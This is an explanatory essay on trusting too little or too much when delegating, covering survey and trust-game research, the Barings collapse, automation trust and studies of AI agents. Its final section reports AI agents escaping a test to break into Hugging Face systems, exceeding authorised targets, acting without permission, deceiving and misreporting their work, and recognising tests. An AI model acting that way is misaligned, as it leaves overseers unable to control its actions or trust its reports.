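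Suppose, using invented figures, that she has £100 and seven in ten partners are honest. An honest partner returns 20 times the square root of what she invests, so she gets back £140 if she invests £49. She invests the amount that seems best given her beliefs.

| Share of partners she thinks are honest | Amount she invests | What she has at the end, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1 | £113 |
| 40% | £16 | £140 |
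| 70% | £49 | £149 |
| 100% | £100 | £140 |

An investor who trusts everybody doubles her money seven times in ten and loses all of it the other three times. On average she finishes £9 behind an investor who judges people correctly, as does an investor who thinks only 40 per cent of people are honest. The landlady's mistaken beliefs cost her money only if they changed whether she hired the handyman, whereas any mistake by an investor costs her money because it changes how much she invests.

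Butler and colleagues tested the idea on the European Social Survey, in which people rate how much they trust others in general from 0 to 10. They pooled five rounds of interviews conducted in 32 countries between 2002 and 2011. The main analysis covered 102,298 people, fewer than half of the total, because many had not answered all the relevant questions. They then compared household incomes at each level of trust, adjusting for country, age, education, employment, attitude to risk and other factors.

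Income rose with trust up to a score of 7 and then fell. Incomes were 14 per cent lower among people who answered 1 than among those who answered 7, and 7.3 per cent lower among people who answered 10. Butler and colleagues say that trusting too little or too much costs about as much as forgoing college. But they draw that comparison in detail only for the 14 per cent loss, which is about twice the loss from too much trust.

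In most countries, few people give the highest answer, so their lower incomes might reflect something unusual about them. A Swedish survey makes this less likely, because about 2,700 people answered 10, and their incomes were about 7.7 per cent below those of people who answered 9, the group with the highest incomes. Butler and colleagues found that income rose and then fell with trust among young and old Swedes, urban and rural residents, and entrepreneurs and employees. Across Europe, income peaked at a lower level of trust in countries where people trust each other less, as we would expect if strangers there are less reliable.

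In a country where the average answer to the trust question is 5, the estimated best level of trust is about 6.6, so the typical person there trusts too little. Most people lose little money by trusting the wrong amount. About half lose less than 1.6 per cent of what they could earn, but one in ten loses more than 13 per cent. Those with the larger losses typically trust hardly anyone, although the people around them are fairly trustworthy.

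Butler and colleagues conclude that trusting too little costs far more than trusting too much, but this depends heavily on which level of trust brings the highest income. In their formula, the loss grows with the square of the distance from that level, so a two-point error costs the same in either direction. If the best level is 6.6 on the scale from 0 to 10, someone who answers 0 is 6.6 points away and loses about a fifth of his income. Someone who answers 10 is only 3.4 points away and loses about 6 per cent. In Greece and Turkey, where the best level is lower, the two extremes cost about the same.

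### What the income figures cannot prove

Each person in these surveys gave one answer about trust and one about income, so the figures can't show which affects which. People with secure, well-paid jobs may find it easier to trust because they can better afford a loss. Butler and colleagues reply that this could explain why income and trust rise together but not why income falls at the highest levels of trust. That's true, but the two halves of the curve could have different causes. Perhaps wealth makes people more trusting, and some of those who answer 10 have chosen worse-paid work for reasons the survey doesn't record.

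The researchers also tried to isolate the part of trust that people inherit from their parents. If a Spaniard's answer was a tenth of the way up the range of Spanish answers, they replaced it with the answer a tenth of the way up the range for children of Spanish emigrants in other countries. The best level of trust hardly changed. But each person's place in the range still depended on his own answer. If losing his job had made the Spaniard less trusting, he would have moved down the range, and the substitute answer would have been lower too. So the method probably removes less of the effect of people's own experiences on their trust than it appears to.

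Studies that interview the same people repeatedly deal with this better. The review by Fetchenhauer and colleagues describes a 2016 study by Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht, which found that more trusting Americans and Germans had higher incomes up to nine years later, even after allowing for earlier income, education and health. A 2021 study found something similar, but a 2025 study by Brandt and colleagues found no significant effect. As the review describes them, these studies test whether trust helps overall, so they provide little evidence on whether people can trust too much.

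There is also some direct evidence that trusting people are cheated more often. One round of the European survey included questions about bad treatment in the past five years, for instance by a plumber or builder who overcharged or did unnecessary work. At first sight, trusting people reported fewer such experiences. But being cheated may make people less trusting, and suspicious people may notice more cheating or imagine it.

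Butler and colleagues tried to get round this problem by using the freedom that managers gave people at work as an indirect indicator of their trust in others. They reasoned that trustworthy employees get more freedom, and that trustworthy people assume others are like themselves. By this method, greater trust led to people being cheated more often by banks, food sellers, repairers and sellers of second-hand goods. The reasoning is clever but rather fragile, because employees with a lot of freedom may also be more skilled, as the researchers acknowledge, and therefore better at recognising an inflated bill.

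The survey question is also a limited guide to delegation because it measures trust in people in general, while delegation depends on trust in a particular person. For example, a landlady who believes that most people are honest may still ask a handyman for references.

### Strangers are more honest than people expect

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning studied this question in *Do People Trust Too Much or Too Little?* (2009), using a simple form of the trust game. As Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe it in *Trust versus Rationality*, a player can keep $5 or give it to an anonymous stranger, in which case it grows to $20. The stranger then either returns $10 or keeps everything. A player who gives the money away comes out ahead on average if more than half of strangers return the $10.

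Players also named the lowest chance of winning at which they would gamble $5 to win $10. A player who cares only about money should trust the stranger if she thinks the chance of getting $10 back is at least that high.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance players gave that the stranger would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Strangers who returned it | 79% | 90% |
| Players whose own answers justified trusting | 30% | 30% |
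| Players who trusted | 64% | 56% |

The players greatly underestimated how many strangers would return the money, yet 64 per cent trusted them, about twice the 30 per cent whose own answers justified it. These errors partly cancelled out. Because 79 per cent of strangers returned the money, trusting one earned $2.90 on average. Averaged over the whole group, players gained $1.86 each, compared with the 87 cents they would have gained if only those whose answers justified trusting had done so.

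Dunning and colleagues think people trust strangers partly because refusing would insult them. In a 2025 study, they gave students the trust game and another game with the same payoffs, in which both players chose at the same time, so neither responded to the other. About 60 per cent took the risk in the trust game, and about a third did in the other. The students were a little more optimistic about their partners in the trust game, which explains some but not most of the difference. In pilot studies, people compared the trust game to helping a colleague or doing a favour, and the other game to chess or poker.

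This reluctance to give offence could lead people to trust too much when they delegate ordinary work. A homeowner who has spent a friendly hour showing a builder round her kitchen may find it awkward to ask for the names of former clients, and may hire him without checking despite her doubts.

Researchers have found the same underestimate many times since. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that roughly 75 per cent of people honour trust in such games and that others underestimate this by 20 to 30 per cent. They found this underestimate in Europe and the United States, in children as young as eight, and in all 51 seminars they ran for senior managers at an international bank. But most of this work comes from one group of researchers and uses much the same game.

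The game may also make people look more reliable than they would be in a job, because the stranger can choose only between an obviously decent option and an obviously greedy one. When Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe let receivers send back any amount, senders on average got back slightly less than they had sent. Similarly, a builder who would never run off with a deposit might still bill for more hours than he worked. The game also doesn't test whether people overestimate how well others do their work, since returning $10 takes no skill.

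### Why undertrust can last

People can meet strangers all their lives without learning how honest strangers are, because they seldom find out what they missed by refusing someone. When a principal doesn't give an agent the job, as when the landlady sealed the shower herself, the agent has no chance to prove the principal wrong.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) tested this explanation in *Why So Cynical?*. Participants watched 56 short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one in the game. One group never found out what the people in the videos had done. Another found out only about the people they had trusted, as happens in ordinary life. A third found out about everyone.

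All the groups began by underestimating the people they saw, and offering money for accurate estimates made no difference. Only the group that learned about everyone became noticeably less cynical. The original paper reports that this group's bias shrank, while the later review describes it as vanishing.

The same gap can produce undertrust in a landlady who starts with no bias. Suppose she thinks a new handyman is 90 per cent reliable, and holds this view about as firmly as if she had seen him do nine good jobs out of ten. If he botches his first job, her estimate falls to nine in eleven, or about 82 per cent, which is below her break-even point of 84. If he does the first job well but botches the second, it falls to ten in twelve, or 83 per cent. Either way, she stops hiring him. A handyman who does 95 per cent of jobs well has about a one in ten chance of botching one of his first two,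 and if he does, she will never discover her mistake. But if a poor worker happens to do those two jobs well, she will hire him again and soon find out that he is unreliable.

*If only we knew how trustworthy we are* (Psychologie Aktuell) reports some psychologists' argument that people may underestimate others as a sensible precaution against serious mistakes, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". Demanding better odds does make sense when a mistake would be expensive, but the landlady has already done so. Her break-even point is as high as 84 per cent mainly because she would lose £400 from a leak. If she also lowers her estimate of the handyman because leaks are expensive, she counts the same danger twice.

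She could learn some of what she is missing by asking neighbours how the men she rejected had worked out. A company could likewise follow the careers of a few applicants it turned down. Few principals seem to do this, perhaps because it takes time and can only reveal their own mistakes.

### Paying to keep control

A principal can refuse to delegate even when she judges the agent accurately, because she likes to decide. Michael Große gave a desire for control as one of his reasons for avoiding the EA Funds. An observer could mistake such a refusal for undertrust.

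Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening (2013) studied the desire for control in *The Lure of Authority*. Pairs of people had to choose a project, and each person could spend effort to find out which was best. The person with authority made the choice, and the other could only make a recommendation. Principals, who started with the authority, often kept it when handing it to their agent would have earned them more. Whoever had authority also tended to put more effort into the search than was worthwhile, while many subordinates put in too little. But a principal might have kept control because she expected, rightly or wrongly, that her agent would be lazy, and not because she wanted control itself.

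*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separated the two explanations. Each principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate the decision. If she cared only about money, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been worth the same to her at that effort. Each option was a gamble with known prizes and chances, and the researchers later asked her to price both gambles as plain lotteries, with no agent and nothing to decide. On average, people valued the delegation gamble about 17 per cent more highly. They had been giving up that much to stay in charge, and doubts about the agent's effort couldn't explain it because the principal had set that effort herself.

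In *The Control Premium*, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) asked people how likely they and their partner were each to answer a quiz question correctly, and let them bet on either one. By their own estimates, people would have earned the most by betting on themselves 56 per cent of the time, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control.

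In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017), Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot also found that people in their experiment delegated too rarely to make the most money, whether they stood to gain or to lose. Overconfidence in their own ability didn't explain this, and they seemed to know that their choices were costing them money.

Later experiments by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel suggest that people mainly dislike having somebody else interfere with their results. They may be more willing to hand over unpleasant decisions. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found that people would hand over a choice between a fair and an unfair division of money, and that much of the blame for an unfair choice then fell on the person who made it for them.

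A preference for control works like an extra cost of delegating. Suppose the landlady would pay £25 for the satisfaction of sealing the shower herself. Her overhead rises from £20 to £45 and her break-even probability from 0.84 to 0.89, so she will turn away a man she correctly judges to be 86 per cent reliable. That decision costs her £10 on average and gives her something worth £25, so it is not a mistake. If a manager kept a decision from his staff for the same reason, his employer would bear the cost.

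Good evidence about an agent can show whether a principal underestimates him or has another reason for not delegating. If the landlady reads twenty excellent references and hires the man, she had been underestimating him. If she agrees that he is excellent but still applies the sealant herself, better evidence won't make her delegate.

### Trust inside companies

Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied whether trust affects delegation in almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia (*The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, 2012). Their data included how much a plant manager could invest without asking headquarters and who decided about hiring, products and sales. Firms headquartered in more trusting regions gave their plant managers more discretion.

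Trusting regions may also have better courts or better-educated managers, which would make delegation safer regardless of trust. So Bloom and his colleagues compared plants within multinational companies. Plant managers had more discretion where people in the company's home country tended to trust people in the plant's country. This remained true when they used religious similarity between the two countries to predict trust. But shared religion might also encourage delegation by making it easier for the two sides to understand each other.

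They also found signs that trust allows more efficient firms to grow, because a chief executive who can leave decisions to others can run a larger company. This is some of the best evidence for Gooen's claim that societies gain when people can delegate at higher levels. But companies in less trusting regions may still be right to centralise. If plant managers there are more likely to steal, it may make sense to keep large purchases at headquarters, and the region would gain more from making managers trustworthy than from persuading owners to trust them.

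### How Barings trusted Nick Leeson

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995. The official inquiry published its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) and the statement to Parliament by the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, in Hansard (1995) give good accounts of the findings.

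Nick Leeson joined Barings' futures business in Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. The bank allowed him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying a contract on one and selling it on the other. This carried little risk, because a gain on one exchange would roughly offset a loss on the other. He was not supposed to bet on which way prices would move.

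Almost from the start, he did so in secret. By early 1995 he was betting that Japanese shares would rise and Japanese government bonds would fall. He had also sold options, contracts that exposed the bank to unlimited losses if share prices moved sharply. He hid the losses in a secret account, which he could do because he also ran the back office that processed the paperwork for his trades.

The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million. Japanese share prices then fell, and by 27 February 1995 the losses had reached £827 million. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, more than twice the bank's recorded capital of about £350 million.

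In August 1994, Barings' own auditors warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson and a significant risk that he could override the controls, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). They recommended taking the back office away from him, but nobody did. The Independent reported that the same audit warned that losing him to a competitor would hasten a decline in the Singapore office's profits. The auditors saw that the bank had come to depend on a man with too much power, which is the position Lightcone's rule tries to avoid.

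Later that year, two senior managers complained that they couldn't get detailed answers about the Singapore accounts. The Independent reported that Barings responded by assigning a regional director and Leeson himself to reconcile the figures. On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote that it was unacceptable for Barings to be unable to explain a $100 million shortfall just because Leeson was away. On 13 February, according to The Independent, the bank's head of risk control dismissed a separate $75 million discrepancy as an "operational error". An inquiry report quoted by the newspaper judged that Barings could probably still have saved itself at the end of January, when the losses were a quarter of what they became.

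Managers in London also had evidence in their own books. They sent money to Singapore without independently checking the requests. They seem to have believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients, although clients had put up only about £31 million as security. At one point, trading with hardly any risk apparently brought in over 60 per cent of the revenue from the bank's worldwide derivatives business, and managers did not ask how. High profits from riskless trades are suspicious because other traders would normally compete them away, but Barings apparently took them as a sign of success.

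The inquiry blamed the failure of controls and the confusion of managers, and said that managers have a duty to understand the businesses they run. This partly supports the view that people should delegate only work they could do themselves. But the managers didn't need Leeson's trading skill to compare £300 million with £31 million. They needed to know roughly how his business was meant to make money, and somebody had to be responsible for asking. According to Clarke, nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994.

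Barings should have been better placed to learn than a landlady who turns people away, because it employed Leeson and could see his results. But he wrote the reports of those results, so he could hide what had gone wrong. The bank's formal limits on his discretion gave little protection, because he could exceed them without anyone noticing.

We can't tell from a single disaster how common overtrust is. Governments investigate banks that collapse, but nobody investigates a bank that lost good business because it restricted an honest trader too much.

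### Trusted advisers and their fees

Overtrust can also cost people money gradually, without any fraud. In *Money Doctors* (2015), Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny model investors who hire a manager because they trust him. They compare him to a family doctor, whose patients value reassurance as well as treatment. An investor who trusts her manager is less afraid of the same investment when he manages it than when she or a stranger does. He can therefore charge her more than the service costs him to provide, even when he has competitors.

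In the model, managers on average do worse than the market after fees, yet investors still prefer hiring them to investing alone. Whether this is overtrust depends on what the investor would otherwise have done. Suppose a widow has £50,000 and three choices, each with a steady return invented for this example.

| What she does | Yearly return after fees | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in a savings account | 1% | £61,000 |
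| Hires an adviser who charges 1.5% | 3.5% | £99,500 |
| Buys a cheap fund that follows the market | 4.8% | £127,700 |

The adviser makes his client £38,500 richer if she would have been too nervous to buy shares without him, but costs her £28,200 if she would have bought the cheap fund. She may be right that he is honest and still trust him too much by expecting him to beat the market.

The theory also predicts that trusted managers will pander to their clients. If investors are excited about technology shares, a manager can attract more money by selling those shares than by advising against them. Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar found something similar in *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), when they sent trained actors to see real advisers. The advisers often encouraged clients to chase recent gains, and recommended expensive funds even to clients who already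 had cheap, well-diversified ones.

Costly financial advice can be sincere. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that Canadian advisers traded often and chose expensive funds for themselves, much as they did for their clients, and continued to do so after leaving the industry. Clients may therefore be right to trust such an adviser's goodwill but still overestimate his competence, a problem that catching dishonest advisers wouldn't solve.

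Requiring advisers to reveal their commissions may not keep clients from following bad advice. Dunning and colleagues cite research by Sunita Sah and others, published in 2019, in which clients found it harder to reject advice after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, because rejecting it would have implied that they thought the adviser was dishonest. Reluctance to insult people, which leads players to trust strangers in laboratory games, can also keep a client with a bad adviser.

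### When each error prevails

When people deal with strangers over modest stakes, they probably trust too little more often than too much. They start out too pessimistic, and they seldom learn what someone they refused would have done. Overtrust is more likely to persist with an established agent whose results the principal can't check, especially if he supplies the reports or the damage takes years to appear. Neither Barings nor the widow could easily see how much better off they would have been with a different agent.

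The same people can trust too much and then too little. In *Trust Busting* (2018), Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker found that after Bernard Madoff's investment fund was exposed as a fraud, people in communities with victims withdrew money from other investment advisers and put more in the bank. Many of those advisers were presumably honest, so some savers who had been too ready to trust an adviser may have become too suspicious to use a good one.

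Becoming more suspicious of everyone is a poor defence against cheats. *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, reports that cynics are worse than other people at identifying liars, although 85 per cent of people would choose a cynic for the job. This is only a correlation, and cynicism may not cause the weakness. People who can't tell liars from honest people may have good reason to avoid everyone, but avoiding everyone also gives them less practice at telling the two apart.

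The two errors also differ in who loses from them. Butler and colleagues point out that excessive mistrust leaves everyone poorer, because work or trade that would have benefited both sides never happens. When a cheat takes an investor's money, the cheat gains what the investor loses, so society loses less than the investor does. This could help explain why more trusting countries tend to be richer even though the most trusting individuals are not. The argument doesn't apply when misplaced trust benefits nobody, as when it leads to a flooded flat.

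The landlady's small trial jobs can reveal undertrust if she sometimes gives them to people she would normally refuse. To find overtrust, a principal has to recheck the people she no longer questions, using evidence they didn't provide. At Barings, that would have meant asking the clients in London's books whether they had borrowed the money.

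## Trust in machines that do delegated work

Pilots and factory operators handed work to machines long before language models existed. Much of the vocabulary of overtrust comes from the psychologists and engineers who studied these operators and pilots from the 1980s onwards. They had an advantage over researchers who study trust between humans, because they could build a machine that failed one time in ten and see whether its users trusted it accordingly.

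### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In *Trust between Humans and Machines, and the Design of Decision Aids* (1987), Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust a machine much as they come to trust each other. First they find that it behaves predictably, then that they can depend on it, and eventually they have faith that it will cope with situations they haven't seen. Muir thought users should match their trust to the machine's real trustworthiness, which she called calibration, and that designers shouldn't simply try to increase trust.

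In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the two main failures misuse and disuse. Misuse means relying on a machine too much, and disuse means neglecting one that would help. In a well-known case of misuse, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, and the equipment had switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The officers trusted the display for more than a day without properly checking it against their other instruments.

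Disuse often begins with false alarms. Suppose the landlady fits a leak detector that never misses a leak but gives a false alarm on one night in a hundred. If a leak occurs on one night in a thousand, only about one alarm in eleven will be real, and after a few wasted trips she may switch it off. But if a missed leak would cost her £400 and she values the sleep lost on each trip at £10, she should keep getting up, because each trip avoids an average loss of about £36.

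John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) made calibration more precise. A user's trust should be right overall, but it should also rise and fall with the machine's ability and be specific to particular functions and moments. A driver whose car steers well on motorways and badly through roadworks might trust it moderately everywhere. That would be right on average, but she would rely on the car too much at roadworks and too little on motorways.

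### Confidence in the machine and in oneself

In an earlier experiment, Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), they found that people generally used the automatic controllers when they trusted the controllers more than themselves, and took over when they trusted themselves more. Some people leaned towards manual control whatever the circumstances.

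The rule is sensible if people judge both themselves and the machine correctly, but they can be wrong about either. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Andreas Fügener and colleagues (2022) had people sort images into categories with an AI system that was better at the task than they were. When the AI system chose which images to pass to people, the two together did better than the system alone. When people chose which images to pass to the system, they gained nothing from being able to delegate. They seemed to appreciate the help and tried to pass on the images they found difficult, but they were poor at telling which ones those were.

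An invented example shows why this is harmful. Of 100 images, half are easy and half are hard. A woman gets 96 per cent of the easy ones and 44 per cent of the hard ones right, while the machine gets 80 per cent of each kind right.

| Who sorts the images | Number right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| She sorts them all | 70 |
| The machine sorts them all | 80 |
| She keeps the easy ones and passes on the hard ones | 88 |
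| She passes on half of them but can't tell which are hard | 75 |

In the last row, the principal knows exactly how good the machine is, yet she would still do better to give it all the work. Good delegation therefore requires both justified trust in the agent and a fair idea of what the principal would have achieved without it.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI systems were much weaker than current ones.

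### Letting a machine answer unseen

Much of this research is about advice more than delegation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that in most studies the human made the decisions and the AI system assisted on tasks the researchers chose. A principal who reads an answer before accepting it is in a different position from one who lets the machine act before she knows what it will do.

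Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both decisions with the same people in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They put 23 experienced quiz players into nine teams, which picked AI teammates from a pool of 16 and played 24 games. In one part of each game, a moderator read out a question whose clues became gradually easier, and the first player to buzz could answer. A correct answer earned ten points. A wrong one usually lost five and shut the whole team out of the question. The AI teammates could buzz without permission unless the team had muted them for the rest of the game, so leaving one unmuted meant delegating to it without seeing its answer first.

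In the other part, the team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw its two AI teammates' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided what to submit.

| Answer to the second kind of question | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever AI teammate did better on that question | 77.6% |
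| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than a perfect choice between their two machines would have done, which is well above the average result in Vaccaro's collection. One reason is that the question writers had aimed for questions on which people and machines would have different blind spots. The players also learned as they went, and when the two AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time at first and 75 per cent by the end. Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent of cases and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent.

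The teams found it harder to decide when to let a machine answer unseen. Muting helped, since eight of the nine teams scored more with it than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active throughout. But they muted at the best moment only 9 per cent of the time. In 73 per cent of cases they acted too late, often after the machine had cost them points. In the other 18 per cent they acted too early, by an average of nearly ten questions in a game of twenty. (The paper also gives an average of 3.4 questions too early across all the decisions, which is impossible if the other figures are right.)

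Some teams muted an agent early on after a single absurd mistake. One agent buzzed after a clue about a man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. A muted agent can't regain trust in its buzzing, just as a handyman can't regain trust in his work after the landlady stops hiring him, although teams could still see how the agent did on the other questions.

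The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models would presumably answer more questions correctly, but they are less likely to have removed the difficulty of judging a machine whose answers arrive too late to stop.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

A language model that can both correct essays and plan holidays may be much better at one than the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people judge an AI system's ability separately for each task. The 240 participants used what seemed to be one AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted its answers to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants repeatedly chose whether to accept its output or act for themselves.

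Participants carried their opinions of the system from one task to the next. Someone who rated its accuracy ten points higher than another person did at the end of one task rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next. They had little reason to think that the system's accuracy on the grammar exercise would predict its accuracy at planning holidays, although some carry-over is reasonable when the same company has built a system for both jobs.

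They also revised their beliefs at roughly half the rate implied by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Suppose a user initially thinks the system's travel plans are 80 per cent reliable, and its mistakes should lower her estimate to 60 per cent. She will lower it only to about 70. If delegating is worthwhile only above 65 per cent, she will keep delegating when she should stop. The same slowness leads to undertrust when the machine turns out better than she expected.

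Whether people relied on the system depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. The paper is less clear about self-confidence, the other half of Lee and Moray's rule. According to its abstract, self-confidence separately reduced reliance, but according to its introduction, self-confidence didn't predict delegation once beliefs about the system were taken into account.

People can also trust a system without delegating to it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) covers 392 trials in which participants rated their trust in a system and then chose what to do. They handed the task over completely in 12.2 per cent of trials, checked the output in 58.7 per cent and rejected help in the rest. Even when their trust was high, they kept control 79.3 per cent of the time.

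Much of that figure could reflect good sense rather than undertrust. The landlady did best to check the work even of a handyman who was 90 per cent reliable, and someone who rates a machine highly may think it about as reliable as that. To show undertrust, a researcher would need to know how reliable the machine was and what a check cost.

### Actions nobody authorised

An agent that sends emails can displease the person it works for even when the email is good. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a study in which twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech gave five everyday jobs to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The agent had to find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internships, plan two days of work and check an assignment before submission. After each job, the students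 rated the agent from 1 to 5 on trust, usefulness and five other criteria.

Trust fell most sharply after the email, to an average of 3.10, and the students' wish for the agent to ask before acting rose to 4.65. The assignment check didn't provoke the same reaction although more was at stake, apparently because the students could verify the result. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for what the students felt when the agent did something they wouldn't have authorised, even if it succeeded. Baier's babysitter causes the same kind of regret when she paints the nursery purple, even if she paints it neatly.

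The study is small, and the email was the only job in which the agent contacted somebody else. The students may have minded that the email couldn't be recalled, that a professor would read it, or that it was sent in their name, and one task isn't enough to tell these reasons apart. Still, the result fits earlier research by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who found that pilots were confused by cockpit automation that did something correct but unexpected.

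Pochampally and colleagues also mention a principle from the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, that an automated assistant should compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking. Suppose an interruption costs the user £1 worth of time and an unwanted email does £50 worth of damage. The agent should then ask before sending an email if the chance that she would object is above 2 per cent. If undoing a file move would take her £2 worth of effort, the agent should ask before moving the file if that chance is above 50 per cent. So the same agent may sensibly have wide discretion over files and almost none over email, which is roughly what the students wanted.

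### Matching trust to the task

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a general scheme for such choices in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They argue that to calibrate her trust, a principal needs accurate information about what the agent can do, in a form she can understand, and must know her own abilities just as accurately. An AI system that delegates work to other systems or to people needs the same knowledge about them.

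They admit this is hard to achieve. Current models are often confident when wrong, and explanations of how a system works may be unreliable or take too much work to produce for every task. People also tend to lose trust quickly after an unexpected error. The proposal therefore relies heavily on features of the task, which are often easier to judge than the agent.

| Feature of the task | Less trust needed | More trust needed |
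|---|---|---|
| How easily someone can verify the result | A mathematical proof | Open-ended research |
| Whether someone can undo the action | Drafting an email | Sending one |
| How much private background the agent needs | A self-contained job | A job that draws on personal history |

Tomašev and colleagues think delegation can be "trustless" for a task at the easy end of the first row, because a proof-checking program will catch an error no matter who made it. That agrees with the view that checks can replace trust. At the other end, the principal must either find an agent she has good reason to trust or pay for expensive oversight. They add that closely monitoring high-stakes work may cost so much that a human agent would be cheaper.

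They also worry about long chains of delegation. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without thinking about them. When a task passes from one agent to a second and then a third, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain because each instruction looks acceptable on its own. They want agents to stop and question a request that is permitted but ambiguous. An agent that questions too much is like the builder who phones before every cut, so designers would have to decide how ambiguous a request must be before an agent questions it.

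### The model OpenAI held back

In July 2026 an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that OpenAI had told the agent to attack computer systems in the test and had weakened its usual refusals, and that the agent was looking for solutions to the test when it broke in. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions. DeBardeleben thinks, on the available evidence, that the agent was still pursuing the objective it had been given.

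OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, while the new GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The company told customers they could delegate with greater confidence in the new model's judgement. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the strength of the zero as evidence depends on the number of cases. Fifty cases without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

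The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in this respect, and in late September OpenAI cancelled its planned October release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that, in testing, the model pressed on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

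The same model had become better at finishing difficult jobs. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is complete, and that Jain found it hard to balance persistence against staying within scope. Employers have the same problem with people, because a persistent agent gets past obstacles, including limits the principal set on purpose.

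OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is a serious fault in an agent whose principal relies on its reports, as Barings relied on Nick Leeson's.

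The same safety report found more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. If a handyman works well during his trial and badly afterwards, the trial is a poor guide to his later work. A model that recognises tests could make them unreliable in the same way, whether or not anyone intended it.

The episode is a fairly encouraging case of withheld delegation, because somebody had evidence that distinguished a worse agent from a better one and acted on it. Most people who use ChatGPT have never studied how its models behave, so they rely on OpenAI's checks, much as the newcomer who hires a builder in a strictly licensed town relies on the licensing board. But OpenAI also sells the models, and customers have to trust it to hold back the next one that falls short, even when a competitor may be about to release a model.

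### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

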